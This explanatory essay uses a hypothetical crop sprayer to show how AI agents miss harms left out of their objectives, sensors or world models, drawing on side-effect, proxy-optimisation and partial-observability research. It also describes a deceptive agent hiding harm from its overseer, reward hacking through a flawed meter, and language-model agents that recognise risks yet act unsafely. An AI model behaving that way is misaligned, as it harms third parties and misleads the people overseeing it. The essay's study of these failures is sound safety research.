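# How well AI agents register harms outside their goals and sensors

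## What it means for an agent to register a consequence

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a warehouse robot and a language model that sends emails and edits files through software tools. An agent can injure someone while completing its task without the injury having played any part in its choice of actions. AI safety researchers mostly study this problem as one of side effects, while philosophers debate what it takes to see that something matters morally. Both lines of work bear on how well an agent registers a harm that its goal does not mention and its sensors may not detect.

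A hypothetical crop sprayer helps introduce the vocabulary. The sprayer drives itself around a farmer's field and earns reward for every square metre of crop it covers with pesticide. Its only camera points straight down. One windy morning, children are playing behind the hedge at the edge of the field. As the sprayer works the last strip, the wind carries droplets over the hedge and the children breathe them in. The sprayer still earns full reward because it covered the whole field.

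The sprayer is the agent. Its objective is what it is meant to achieve, here covered area; another agent's objective may be a task that someone states in words. An observation is whatever reaches the agent through its sensors or inputs, here a picture of the soil and leaves below. The agent's world model is its representation of the world, which it uses to predict what its actions will do. The sprayer's model might hold a map of the field, its own position and the level in the tank. The drift is a side effect, which is a change that the agent causes but that isn't part of its objective. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) says harmful side effects occur because the agent's operation affects aspects of the environment that its model and objective don't cover.

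The usual mathematical model for such agents is the Markov decision process, which Rawat and Rust (2026) set out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It has states s, actions a, a reward r(s, a), a probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a discount factor β between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards worth less. The agent looks for the rule for choosing actions that maximises the expected sum of βᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) over time. For the sprayer, r is newly covered area. The children are part of s and the wind affects p, but r includes neither, and theorists have proved that under certain conditions hard optimisation sacrifices whatever the reward omits. The model also assumes that the agent has access to s, but the sprayer has only its observation, which is the same whether or not there are children behind the hedge. Partial observability is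 the condition in which different states of the world can look alike to the agent.

### Five steps at which the harm can drop out

To register a consequence, an agent has to sense or infer it, represent it, recognise that it matters and take it into account when choosing. It also has to predict the consequence, since the harm usually hasn't happened yet when the agent chooses. Suppose five sprayers each have a rule to close their nozzles when they register harm to a person. Each could still fail to protect the children if a different one of these five steps failed and everything else worked.

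The machine described above fails at sensing. Its observations are the same whether or not the children are there, so the later steps cannot take the children into account. A better camera could fix this, but so could inference. With a map showing a school beside the field and a clock showing break time, the machine could reasonably guess that children were behind the hedge.

A second sprayer has a side camera that captures the children. But its world model sorts everything into crop, soil and obstacle, so it classifies a child as an obstacle, just as it would a post. This is a failure of representation, which has also occurred in household robots. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor after mistaking it for dust.

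The third sprayer fails at prediction. Its world model has people in the right places but droplets falling straight down, so it forecasts a dose of zero on the far side of the hedge.

The fourth agent correctly predicts how much pesticide will land on the children, but it stores that figure just as it stores the figure for the grass verge, because nothing in the system marks one as worse than the other. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe the same failure in a robot that observes the scratch it has made on a wall but does nothing to avoid the next one, because it has no information that scratches are undesirable.

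In the fifth, a hazard detector labels the forecast as harm to people and passes the label to the planner, which ranks routes by area alone. The harm has gone through every step except weighing. (A penalty that is merely too small is a milder fault: the harm then counts in the choice, and loses.)

For a plain reward maximiser, the fourth and fifth failures are hard to separate, because a consequence can matter to such an agent only through its value in r, and a value of zero accounts for both failures. They are easier to separate in systems with a separate hazard detector, and in language models, which can describe a harm accurately and then go ahead with the action. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly divide ethical competence into understanding moral reasons and acting on that understanding. They judge that language models understand moral reasons far better than they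 act on them.

### Why watching the agent is often not enough

All five machines behave the same way on the windy morning. Changing the scene reveals differences between some of them, and examining their internal records reveals more.

| Step that fails | Children behind the hedge, downwind | Child walks under the nozzles | Internal record of the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Sprays | Stops spraying | No trace of children |
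| Representation | Sprays | Keeps spraying | Some obstacles |
| Prediction | Sprays | Stops spraying | Children, dose zero |
| Recognition | Sprays | Keeps spraying | Children, correct dose, no alert |
| Weighing | Sprays | Keeps spraying | Children, correct dose, alert |

Two of the machines stop when a child is under the nozzles. Adding a sideways camera would fix the one that fails at sensing but not the one that fails at prediction. The other three carry on wherever the children stand, and only their records distinguish them. A machine's behaviour on its own task can also help identify its fault. For example, a sprayer that aims upwind to keep the dose on the crop evidently has a model of drift. But all this assumes that each machine has only one fault. If a machine lacks both a side view and a category for people, adding a side camera changes nothing, and the farmer may wrongly conclude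 that the sensors were never a problem.

The same difficulty arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. According to Rawat and Rust, one of the field's basic problems is that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the agent's order of preference. The ambiguity is worse when the observer also doesn't know how the agent plans. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that no one can infer a reward function from behaviour without assumptions about the planning procedure behind it. For example, a sprayer that gives the children great weight but forecasts drift badly acts like one that forecasts drift well but gives the children no weight.

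The same ambiguity arises with people. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) imagine someone who takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian café in a neighbourhood where the noodle shop is closed. The walker may have been avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the direct route, or may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. A few observed steps could therefore reflect either a preference or a false belief.

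Even if an agent's predictions are accurate everywhere people have observed it, they may be unable to tell which world model it has. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. They construct two world models that agree on every observed probability under both treatments. Then they suppose that a second drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at the higher of its two values. The treatments now succeed with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 under the first model, and 0.8 and 0.4 under the second, so the models recommend opposite treatments. The earlier observations don't show which model the AI has. The paper extends the argument to harm as calculated from the agent's own model, showing that behaviour can limit that quantity to a range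 but cannot in general determine its exact value. Observing the agent in more environments narrows the possibilities, which is why moving the child under the nozzles was informative.

Experimenters can test language models more directly, by asking about each step separately. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 328 records of agents doing something risky with simulated software tools, such as deleting files to free disk space without checking whether the files were important. It turned each record into three tests. In the first, the model read an abstract summary and judged whether the action was risky; every model was right more than 98% of the time. In the second, the model judged the full record, and average accuracy fell to 78.2%. In the third, the model took the agent's place just before the risky step. Models acted safely in 13.3%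 of these cases on average, and the best model did so in 25.6%.

Every record contained a risky action, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored perfectly on the first two tests. The third test began from points where some agent had already gone wrong, and a pass required the top safety score, so the 13.3% figure is a poor guide to ordinary use. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025. The contrast between steps still holds, and another result supports it. When Tang and colleagues added safety guidelines to the prompt, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went from 15.6% to 69.2% on the third test. The situation it faced was the same, so a lack of information about that situation does not explain its earlier score.

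Good behaviour is also hard to interpret, because an agent can avoid a harm without registering it. UAB Reporter (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* by the philosopher Joshua May, researchers at Google DeepMind and others, which distinguishes moral performance, producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A sprayer that spares a hedge only because its tank ran dry shows moral performance without moral competence.

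### Misuse, deception and flaws in the reward

Other things can go wrong with a sprayer near children, and they call for different remedies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) groups risks partly by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, a person does, as when the farmer sends the sprayer to the hedge on a windy day to drive the children off. In mistakes, the AI system causes harm without realising it. The paper's example is an agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. The sprayers that fail at sensing, representation or prediction also fall under mistakes.

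A sprayer that fails at weighing registers the harm and sprays anyway. This is misalignment, which Shah and colleagues define as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. They use "knowingly" in a very broad sense that includes cases where the system hides nothing. Deception is narrower, because a deceptive sprayer would forecast the exposure and then tell the farmer that the hedge was clear. To do that, it must have registered the harm, or at least the farmer's likely reaction to it, well enough to conceal it. A sprayer that fails at recognition does not fit neatly under either mistakes or misalignment, though Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas overlap and leave gaps. They also set mistakes aside, arguing that testing and ordinary safety engineering work well where there is no adversary. That judgement concerns harm on the scale of humanity, which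 is far greater than harm to a few children behind a hedge.

Reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward, is a different problem. Suppose the coverage meter actually counted minutes with the nozzles open. The sprayer could then park at the gate, spray the same patch all day and collect full reward while the farmer's field went untreated. In the original example, the meter was accurate and the farmer got the job he wanted, so repairing the meter would not reduce the children's exposure. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that side effects can occur even when the objective is legitimate and fits the user's goals, because the agent's knowledge is incomplete.

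### Two senses of "perceive"

Someone might say of both the first sprayer and the fourth that it "did not perceive the harm". The first had no image of the children, whereas the fourth had information about the children, the droplets and the dose, and lacked only the information that the dose was bad. The philosopher Robert Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, draws this distinction for living perceivers: seeing a deed that is wrong does not entail seeing its wrongness, and a dog can do the first. People can also see the deed and miss the wrongness. In one of Audi's cases, a domineering man shakes hands with a smaller man of lower status and squeezes until the hand reddens. An onlooker may see all of it and realise only later that it was intimidation.

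Audi also discusses the priest and the Levite in the parable of the Good Samaritan, who see an injured man and pass by on the other side of the road. He writes that they either lack moral perception or respond to contrary motives. Their behavior again doesn't show whether they failed to recognize that the man's injury mattered morally, or recognized it and gave other motives more weight.

Philosophers dispute whether anyone literally perceives wrongness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* reviews several objections, including that moral properties cannot cause experiences and that they have no characteristic look. The five steps do not depend on the answer, since an agent could reach recognition through perception, inference or a trained classifier.

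The fourth step depends on moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, meaning the facts that count for or against an action. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) argue that this ability is the foundation of moral competence because skill at moral argument is useless to an agent that has missed the relevant facts. They sometimes add that the agent must base its actions on those features. The narrower sense, which leaves out this requirement, is more useful here because it separates recognizing the features from weighing them.

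Which facts are relevant depends partly on who can be wronged. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. The children are moral patients and the hedge is not, though it may be valuable to the farmer. It is less clear whether the bees in the hedge are moral patients. A hazard detector that lists only humans would cover the children but miss the bees, and whether that is a fault in the sprayer depends on whether bees are moral patients.

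## Harms left out of the objective

A sprayer rewarded only for coverage has no reason to spare the children, even if it can see them clearly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in the way of the quickest route, the robot will probably knock it over, because an intact vase adds nothing to the reward and going around it takes slightly longer. An objective about one part of a large environment in effect gives no weight to anything else in it.

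The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can foresee and penalise every disruption the robot might cause, such as shorting out a socket or damaging the walls. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves and a disruption tends to undo their work. They added that side effects are only a stand-in for the real concern, negative externalities, which are costs that fall on others, so a side effect that everyone likes is not a problem.

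### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Employers have a similar difficulty when they write contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract that pays a worker. A complete contract would fix the worker's pay for every action in every circumstance, and economists and legal scholars have long held that people can rarely write one. The drafters may not think of a circumstance, may find it too expensive to cover, or may be unable to describe it clearly enough for a court to check. The sprayer's designer could have left out the children for any of these reasons. The parties to a contract also leave some gaps deliberately, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate.

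Gaps in a human contract usually do less damage than gaps in a robot's objective. If a contract pays a mover by the box and doesn't mention vases, she still walks around a vase in her path because she expects that breaking it would cost her money or future work, or make her feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten duties implied terms, and the robot has only the written ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need machines that can work out the implied terms by predicting what a community would condemn. They doubt that designers could write the norms in directly, because the right action varies so much with the situation. For example, if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the mover should take the direct path even if that breaks the vase.

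In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewarding a task that is easy to measure can draw effort away from one that is hard to measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also apply this result to a robot that fetches coffee, which has two tasks, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. A stronger reward for speed could make the robot worse at avoiding injuries.

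### When indifference becomes damage

An indifferent robot would harm people only by chance if safety and speed never competed. The harm becomes systematic when the robot can increase its reward by sacrificing something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a human who values L attributes of the world, s₁ to s_L. On the farm, these might include the area of crop treated and how clean the air is behind the hedge. The human's utility U(s) is continuous and rises with every attribute. The robot maximises a proxy, a substitute objective that rises with only J of the L attributes (J < L) and does not depend on the rest.

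A resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, stops the robot from raising every attribute at once, because C also increases with each one. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot changes the world gradually, and its proxy score approaches the highest value the constraint allows.

If this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the robot's score, so the state would not be final. This need not be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable.

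Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem identifies when it is a disaster. Pick any level of utility u, however low. Optimisation will eventually bring utility down to u or below, whichever attributes the proxy leaves out, under two assumptions:

- The feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.
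- At least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low floor.

The proof uses the same trade as before. A state is acceptable if its utility is at least u. Because the acceptable states form a compact set, one of them has the highest proxy score. Lowering an omitted attribute from that state frees resources for the proxy, which gives a feasible state that scores higher than any acceptable one. A robot whose score approaches the maximum must therefore end up outside the acceptable states, whatever algorithm it uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse, that if the set of acceptable states is not compact for some u, there is a proxy that the robot can maximise while utility keeps returning to u or above.

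### A worked example

Suppose the sprayer has 100 hours left in the season. It spends x hours spraying and y hours waiting by the hedge for the wind to drop, so x + y = 100. The true value of the season is ln x + ln y, so each extra hour of either activity is worth less than the one before, but the proxy counts only x.

| Hours spraying (the proxy) | Hours waiting | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 6.8 |
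| 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

Up to 50 hours, the score and the true value rise together, so a designer who tested only a weak optimiser would see nothing wrong. After that, the value falls at an increasing rate. Going from 50 to 99 hours nearly doubles the score but lowers the value by 3.2 units. The next 0.99 hours raise the score by just 1% and lower the value by another 4.6 units. As y approaches zero, the value drops without limit.

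Both of the theorem's assumptions matter here. If a rule reserved one hour for waiting, the value could never fall below 4.6. If the true value were x + y, an hour of spraying would fully make up for a lost hour of waiting, so every split would have a value of 100 and ignoring y would not lower the value. Using the logarithm assumes instead that no amount of spraying that the machine has time for could make up for losing all the protection.

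Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a system that recommends online content, has a milder outcome. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with revenue and quality at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. The best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. Maximising the proxy raises revenue and quality to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of 14.1, which is worse than at the start but far from catastrophic. How bad the end state is depends on how much people lose when the last of an omitted attribute disappears.

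### What the result depends on

An agent can avoid some harms without doing worse on its objective. If the sprayer could cover the last strip equally well from either side, it might happen to choose the side that kept the drift away from the children. Pursuing the objective can even prevent harm, as when a sprayer aims upwind to keep the dose on the crop. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models agents that divide limited effort between scored and unscored qualities. In the model, work on a scored quality can also improve a related unscored one, but the unscored quality still falls somewhat short unless the two match perfectly.

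A designer could also try to stop the robot from trading away the attributes left out of its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy rises only when utility does. But the robot would have to know what the designer had omitted. Impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much, are meant to remove the need for that knowledge.

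A proxy that includes every attribute can still fail. Neth (2026) objected in *Against Proxy Optimization* that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had considered too narrow a range of proxies, since a proxy can respond to everything people value and still be too simple. Following this suggestion, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. Optimizing one of these proxies can lower human value to a given level if and only if some efficient state has a value that low.

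Every way of using the full 100 hours is efficient in this sense. If the sprayer's proxy is 0.99 ln x + 0.01 ln y, with a weight of 0.99 on spraying and 0.01 on waiting, the sprayer sprays for 99 hours and waits for 1, which gives a true value of 4.6. If the weight on waiting is 0.1, it sprays for 90 hours and waits for 10, and the value is 6.8 out of a possible 7.8. At least in this example, a rough and much too small allowance for the children is enough to get most of the value. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, and that they don't know how likely training is to produce one.

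The theorem also assumes that the robot pushes its score all the way towards the maximum. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that limited optimisation of a flawed proxy can do better than none. They call this Goldilocks' Law. A quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor that Cross and colleagues favour, limits optimisation by picking at random from the top fraction of options instead of always taking the best one. The results below for the sprayer assume that every split of the 100 hours is equally likely to begin with.

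| How the sprayer chooses its hours of spraying | Average true value |
|---|---|
| At random from all splits | 7.2 |
| At random from the top 75% | 7.4 |
| At random from the top 10% | 5.9 |
| At random from the top 1% | 3.6 |
| As close to 100 as possible | Falls without limit |

Selection helps slightly when it is mild but does a lot of damage when it is strong. Someone still has to choose the fraction, and the proxy score doesn't show where to stop. Marklund and colleagues accept that limiting selection also reduces how much good a system can do.

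Finally, the designer may revise the objective while the robot is working. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the human repeatedly update the robot's objective to the attributes that currently matter most, measured by how much utility an extra unit adds relative to the resources it uses. At 90 hours of spraying and 10 of waiting, an extra hour of spraying adds about 1/90 and an extra hour of waiting about 1/10, so the farmer should tell the sprayer to wait more, then stop it when both reach 50 hours. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates raise utility if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the human reacts. If the robot can waste resources, the worst case is so bad that the human should switch it off immediately.

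This remedy is weaker when the harm is hidden from people too, because the human in the model sees the complete state of the world at every step. A farmer who doesn't know that children play behind the hedge has no reason to revise anything.

### Tasks stated in words

An agent built on a language model might be told to "spray the field by noon", which, like the coverage reward, doesn't mention children. According to *Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020), for a conventional reinforcement learner the reward signal marks an action as good. A language model has also learned from a huge amount of human writing, much of it about what people object to. The LessWrong post *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) discusses King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved. It argues that ten years ago people couldn't convey to a computer what their words meant and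 what they actually wanted, and that now they can.

If that is right, language models have picked up many of the implied terms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's robot lacked. The theorem assumes a robot that gives omitted goods no weight, so it would not apply to goods that are missing only from the wording of the task. Marklund and colleagues' argument for catastrophe also looks weaker. They prove that a very capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes needs a prohibitive amount of information to be safe. The basic proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They extend it to agents that generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes and not at all between groups, and argue that the amount of information needed stays prohibitive. A model that has learned that people object to injury in general may generalise much more widely.

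Still, an agent can identify what people want without giving it enough weight. The models Tang and colleagues tested were far better at recognising risks than at avoiding them. One became much safer once the prompt included safety guidelines, so it had evidently not been adding those considerations to its objective on its own.

Wang and Huang state the disagreement more precisely, using a parameter λ, between 0 and 1, for how far an agent's behaviour follows its evaluation rather than aims absorbed from the people it works for. If a good has true weight w and evaluation weight r, the agent gives it a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w. A good that the evaluation misses has r = 0, so it gets only (1 − λ)w. They prove that for any λ above zero, the agent falls short of the best achievable result and neglects unscored goods the most.

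The shortfall can be small, however. In the sprayer example, with all true and evaluation weights set to 1, a λ of 0.5 gives 67 hours of spraying and 33 of waiting, for a true value of 7.7, almost the maximum. The true value falls to 6.7 when λ is 0.9 and to 4.6 when it is 0.99. The shortfall in real systems therefore depends heavily on how large λ is. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation, but they leave the experiments to future work.

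Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools, because every pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs and fifty make 1,225, so evaluators cover a shrinking share of what matters unless their budgets grow about as fast. This is plausible. Their conclusion that distortion therefore grows without bound may also be true, but it doesn't follow from their weights. If values are logarithmic, weights are equal, λ is 0.5, and there is one scored quality per tool and one unscored quality per pair, each unscored quality gets 85% of its ideal effort with ten tools and 96% with fifty. The gap narrows because the scored qualities take a smaller share of the total effort as tools are added.

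The theorem is probably more relevant to how developers train language models than to the instructions users give them. Reinforcement learning optimises a score that leaves things out, but developers commonly limit the optimisation by keeping the model close to its earlier version or stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues note that a deployed model with fixed parameters is not explicitly optimising an objective about outcomes. They leave open whether it might behave as if it were, and when that would be safe.

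In these models, the utility U belongs to the person the agent works for, so the children count only if that person cares about them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about organisations, arguing that an AI system perfectly aligned with its operator can still produce bad outcomes when the operator's goals conflict with other people's. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes that protecting third parties should often be a hard or nearly hard constraint. The system would discard actions that violate it before comparing the rest, much as the rule reserving one hour for waiting limited the sprayer's losses.

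A constraint on specific harms has to name them, but Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that nobody can list every use and output of a general-purpose model. A broad instruction to protect third parties avoids the list but leaves the model to work out who they are and what would hurt them. Researchers have begun to test this ability with tasks that affect animals but don't mention their welfare.

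## Harms left out of the sensors and the world model

An agent whose objective covers everyone's safety can still hurt people if it has no sign that they are there. Suppose the farmer changes the sprayer's objective to include a heavy penalty for harming a child. The sprayer has only its downward camera, so it still can't tell when children are behind the hedge.

Researchers model such cases as partially observable Markov decision processes. These add a set of possible observations to the ordinary model, along with a probability P(o | s) that the agent receives observation o when the world is in state s. The agent can keep a belief, which gives each state a probability based on everything it has observed and done so far:

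bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | o₀, …, oₜ, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁)

*Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) models household robots as agents that assign probabilities to possible states. After each action, the robot predicts how the state has changed, then shifts probability towards the states that make its new observation likely. Household robots often need such beliefs about things they can't see. In Lu, Chen and colleagues' *IS-Bench* (2025), for example, a robot can discover a stained plate only by opening a cabinet.

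An agent's belief covers only the states that its world model can represent. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes known unknowns from unknown unknowns. If an engineer gives a cooking robot a variable for the pan's temperature, the robot can be uncertain about its value. A robot that learned its world model from colour pictures alone may have no such variable, in which case it cannot be uncertain about the temperature.

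### Seven properties of a side effect

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties, including whether the agent can observe them. The last column shows this classification for the pesticide that drifts over the hedge.

| Property | Possible values | Pesticide drift |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Depends on the pesticide and the dose |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Irreversible once the children breathe it in |
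| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Avoidable by waiting for the wind to drop |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Rare, since it takes both wind and children |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | Probabilistic, because gusts vary |
| Observability | Full, partial or unobserved | Unobserved |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or not | Does not prevent it |

Side effects that stop the agent from finishing its task are easier to identify than those, like the drift, that don't affect its score. Half of the ten mitigation methods that Saisubramanian and colleagues survey assume the agent can observe the side effect.

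An agent may not need to observe a harm itself if people tell it when the harm has occurred and it can observe the conditions that cause it. For example, a sprayer with a wind gauge could learn from complaints to leave the last strip for calm days, without ever detecting a child.

### What no rule can separate

Let H mean that children are behind the hedge, and let o be everything the sprayer has observed by the time it chooses. Suppose that every possible o is equally likely with and without the children:

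P(o | H) = P(o | not H)

A rule for stopping assigns each o a probability f(o) of stopping. Summing over all possible observations gives:

P(stop | H) = Σ f(o) P(o | H) = Σ f(o) P(o | not H) = P(stop | not H)

The sprayer therefore stops equally often whether or not the children are there. A rule that protects them on 90% of the mornings when they are there also stops the sprayer on 90% of the mornings when they are not. More memory or computing power would not help, because f can be any function of the observations.

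Bayes' rule gives the same result for beliefs. The odds of H after an observation are the earlier odds multiplied by P(o | H) / P(o | not H), which here is 1, so the sprayer ends up with the probability it started with. It can still use that probability, say 2%, to decide whether to spray beside hedges at all, but not to pick out the dangerous mornings. A clock would help because a reading that falls in break time is more likely when the children are there, so the ratio would no longer be 1.

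Kim and colleagues tested a case close to this limit, using a robot that tilts an opaque bottle over a plate and must not spill rice. Its camera can show a spill but not whether the bottle is full beforehand. They set the robot's alarm threshold to let through about 12% of spills. With only the camera, the robot completed the pour in 14% of trials with a full bottle and 18% with an empty one. Adding a touch sensor to its finger left the first figure at 14% and raised the second to 60%. The camera-only robot was just as safe only because it refused more than 80% of pours, including harmless ones.

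### Where information gets lost

Information can also disappear after it reaches the sensors. A learned world model usually has an encoder, which compresses each observation into a latent, a list of numbers that the planner uses instead. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, point out that two states with the same observation must also have the same latent. A second encoder can therefore recover information that the first one dropped, but only if the sensors captured it.

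Mootz and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze where a planner pushes a ball. The maze also contains a block, which is visible to the camera. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. A safety filter that used the planner's latent representation did not decide correctly in both scenes of any pair. A filter with its own encoder, trained only to predict safety from the same inputs, decided correctly in both scenes for 86% of the pairs.

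The overall error rates did not show this problem, because an agent can meet an overall safety target and still miss one kind of danger much more often. Mootz and colleagues calibrated every filter to miss about 2% of dangerous pushes, and all came close. But the filter on the planner's latent missed 15% of the dangers that the block caused, compared with 3% for the filter with its own encoder.

Better training can repair some gaps in a world model without adding a sensor. In a second experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. With only a colour camera, the robot failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. It always succeeded when it also had an infrared camera. The researchers then trained a world model to reconstruct infrared images from colour ones. With this model and only a colour camera, the robot lifted the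 pan every time, but it did so earlier and at more varied temperatures than with the infrared camera. The model had probably learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still could tell little from the colour images about how hot the wax was.

### Paying to look

An agent can often act to get information it lacks. Suppose the sprayer can pause and raise a camera above the hedge, and there is a 2% chance that children are behind it. On a single scale of losses, the lost time counts as 5, leaving the strip unsprayed as 50, and harming the children as 1,000.

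| Plan | Cost if children are there | Cost if they are not | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray without looking | 1,000 | 0 | 20 |
| Never spray the strip | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Look, and spray only if clear | 55 | 5 | 6 |

Looking first is by far the best plan. If looking added nothing to the loss, the average loss would be 1, so looking is worthwhile as long as it adds no more than 19. Even a poor camera is worth using if it never raises a false alarm and reveals the children more than about 26% of the time.

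If the objective no longer includes the children, the agent faces no penalty for spraying without looking, while looking lowers its score by 5 whatever the camera shows. It therefore never looks, so leaving the children out of the objective also keeps the agent from detecting them. Someone who inspected the sprayer's records would find no trace of children and might wrongly conclude that a better camera would solve the problem.

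Giving the children too little weight can have the same effect. If the objective sets the penalty for harming them at 200, the sprayer will stop for children it happens to detect, because it loses only 50 by stopping. But it now loses 4 on average by spraying blind and 6 by looking first, so it doesn't look. With these odds, it looks only if the penalty is above 300. A test that places a child in plain view would make this machine seem safer than it is.

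Looking is worthwhile only if the chance that children are there is above about 0.5%, so the agent's estimate of that chance also matters. An agent that wrongly puts it at 0.1% won't look, and it may never discover its mistake unless someone reports the harm.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove a general version of this result for single decisions in *Agent Incentives* (2021). A variable has value of information if observing it before choosing would let the agent achieve higher expected utility. They represent the decision as a diagram of causes and effects, and show how to tell from the diagram alone which variables could have such value. Roughly, a variable can have value only if it carries information about some part of the utility that the decision affects, beyond what the decision and the agent's other observations already provide. The children don't affect how much crop the sprayer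 covers, so observing them has no value under the coverage objective, whatever the utilities and probabilities. If children sometimes ran into the field and blocked the sprayer, it would have a reason to look for them, but only to protect its coverage. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) notes that an agent with such a reason may infer the hidden variable from other information or find a way to observe it directly.

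Training can create a similar gap inside the world model. In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) trained small models on pictures with a corner patch that changed at random and determined which action would earn a reward. Pendharkar then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the patch from each model's internal state. In models that learned only by predicting their own next internal state, the probe was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. The patch was random, so keeping it did not improve their predictions. When Pendharkar also trained a model on the reward, the probe was right every time, but that model still dropped features that had no effect on the reward. Models that learned to reconstruct the whole picture kept the patch, along with all the irrelevant detail.

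A child who appears behind the hedge at unpredictable times is like the patch, except that a coverage reward doesn't train the model to keep information about the child either. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) similarly shows that a world model can minimise its training error while discarding information about the instabilities that a controller must correct to keep a robot steady.

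However, adding the harm to the training signal may not be enough. When Mootz and colleagues also trained their world model on safety labels, the share of scene pairs that its filter handled correctly rose only from 0% to 10%. These experiments used small simulated tasks, so they show that such losses can happen but not how common they are in large models.

### Raters who see only part of the behaviour

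Developers often train agents on human ratings instead of a written objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of an agent's behaviour, and training makes the behaviour they prefer more likely. The raters may see only part of what the agent did, such as its final answer or a log.

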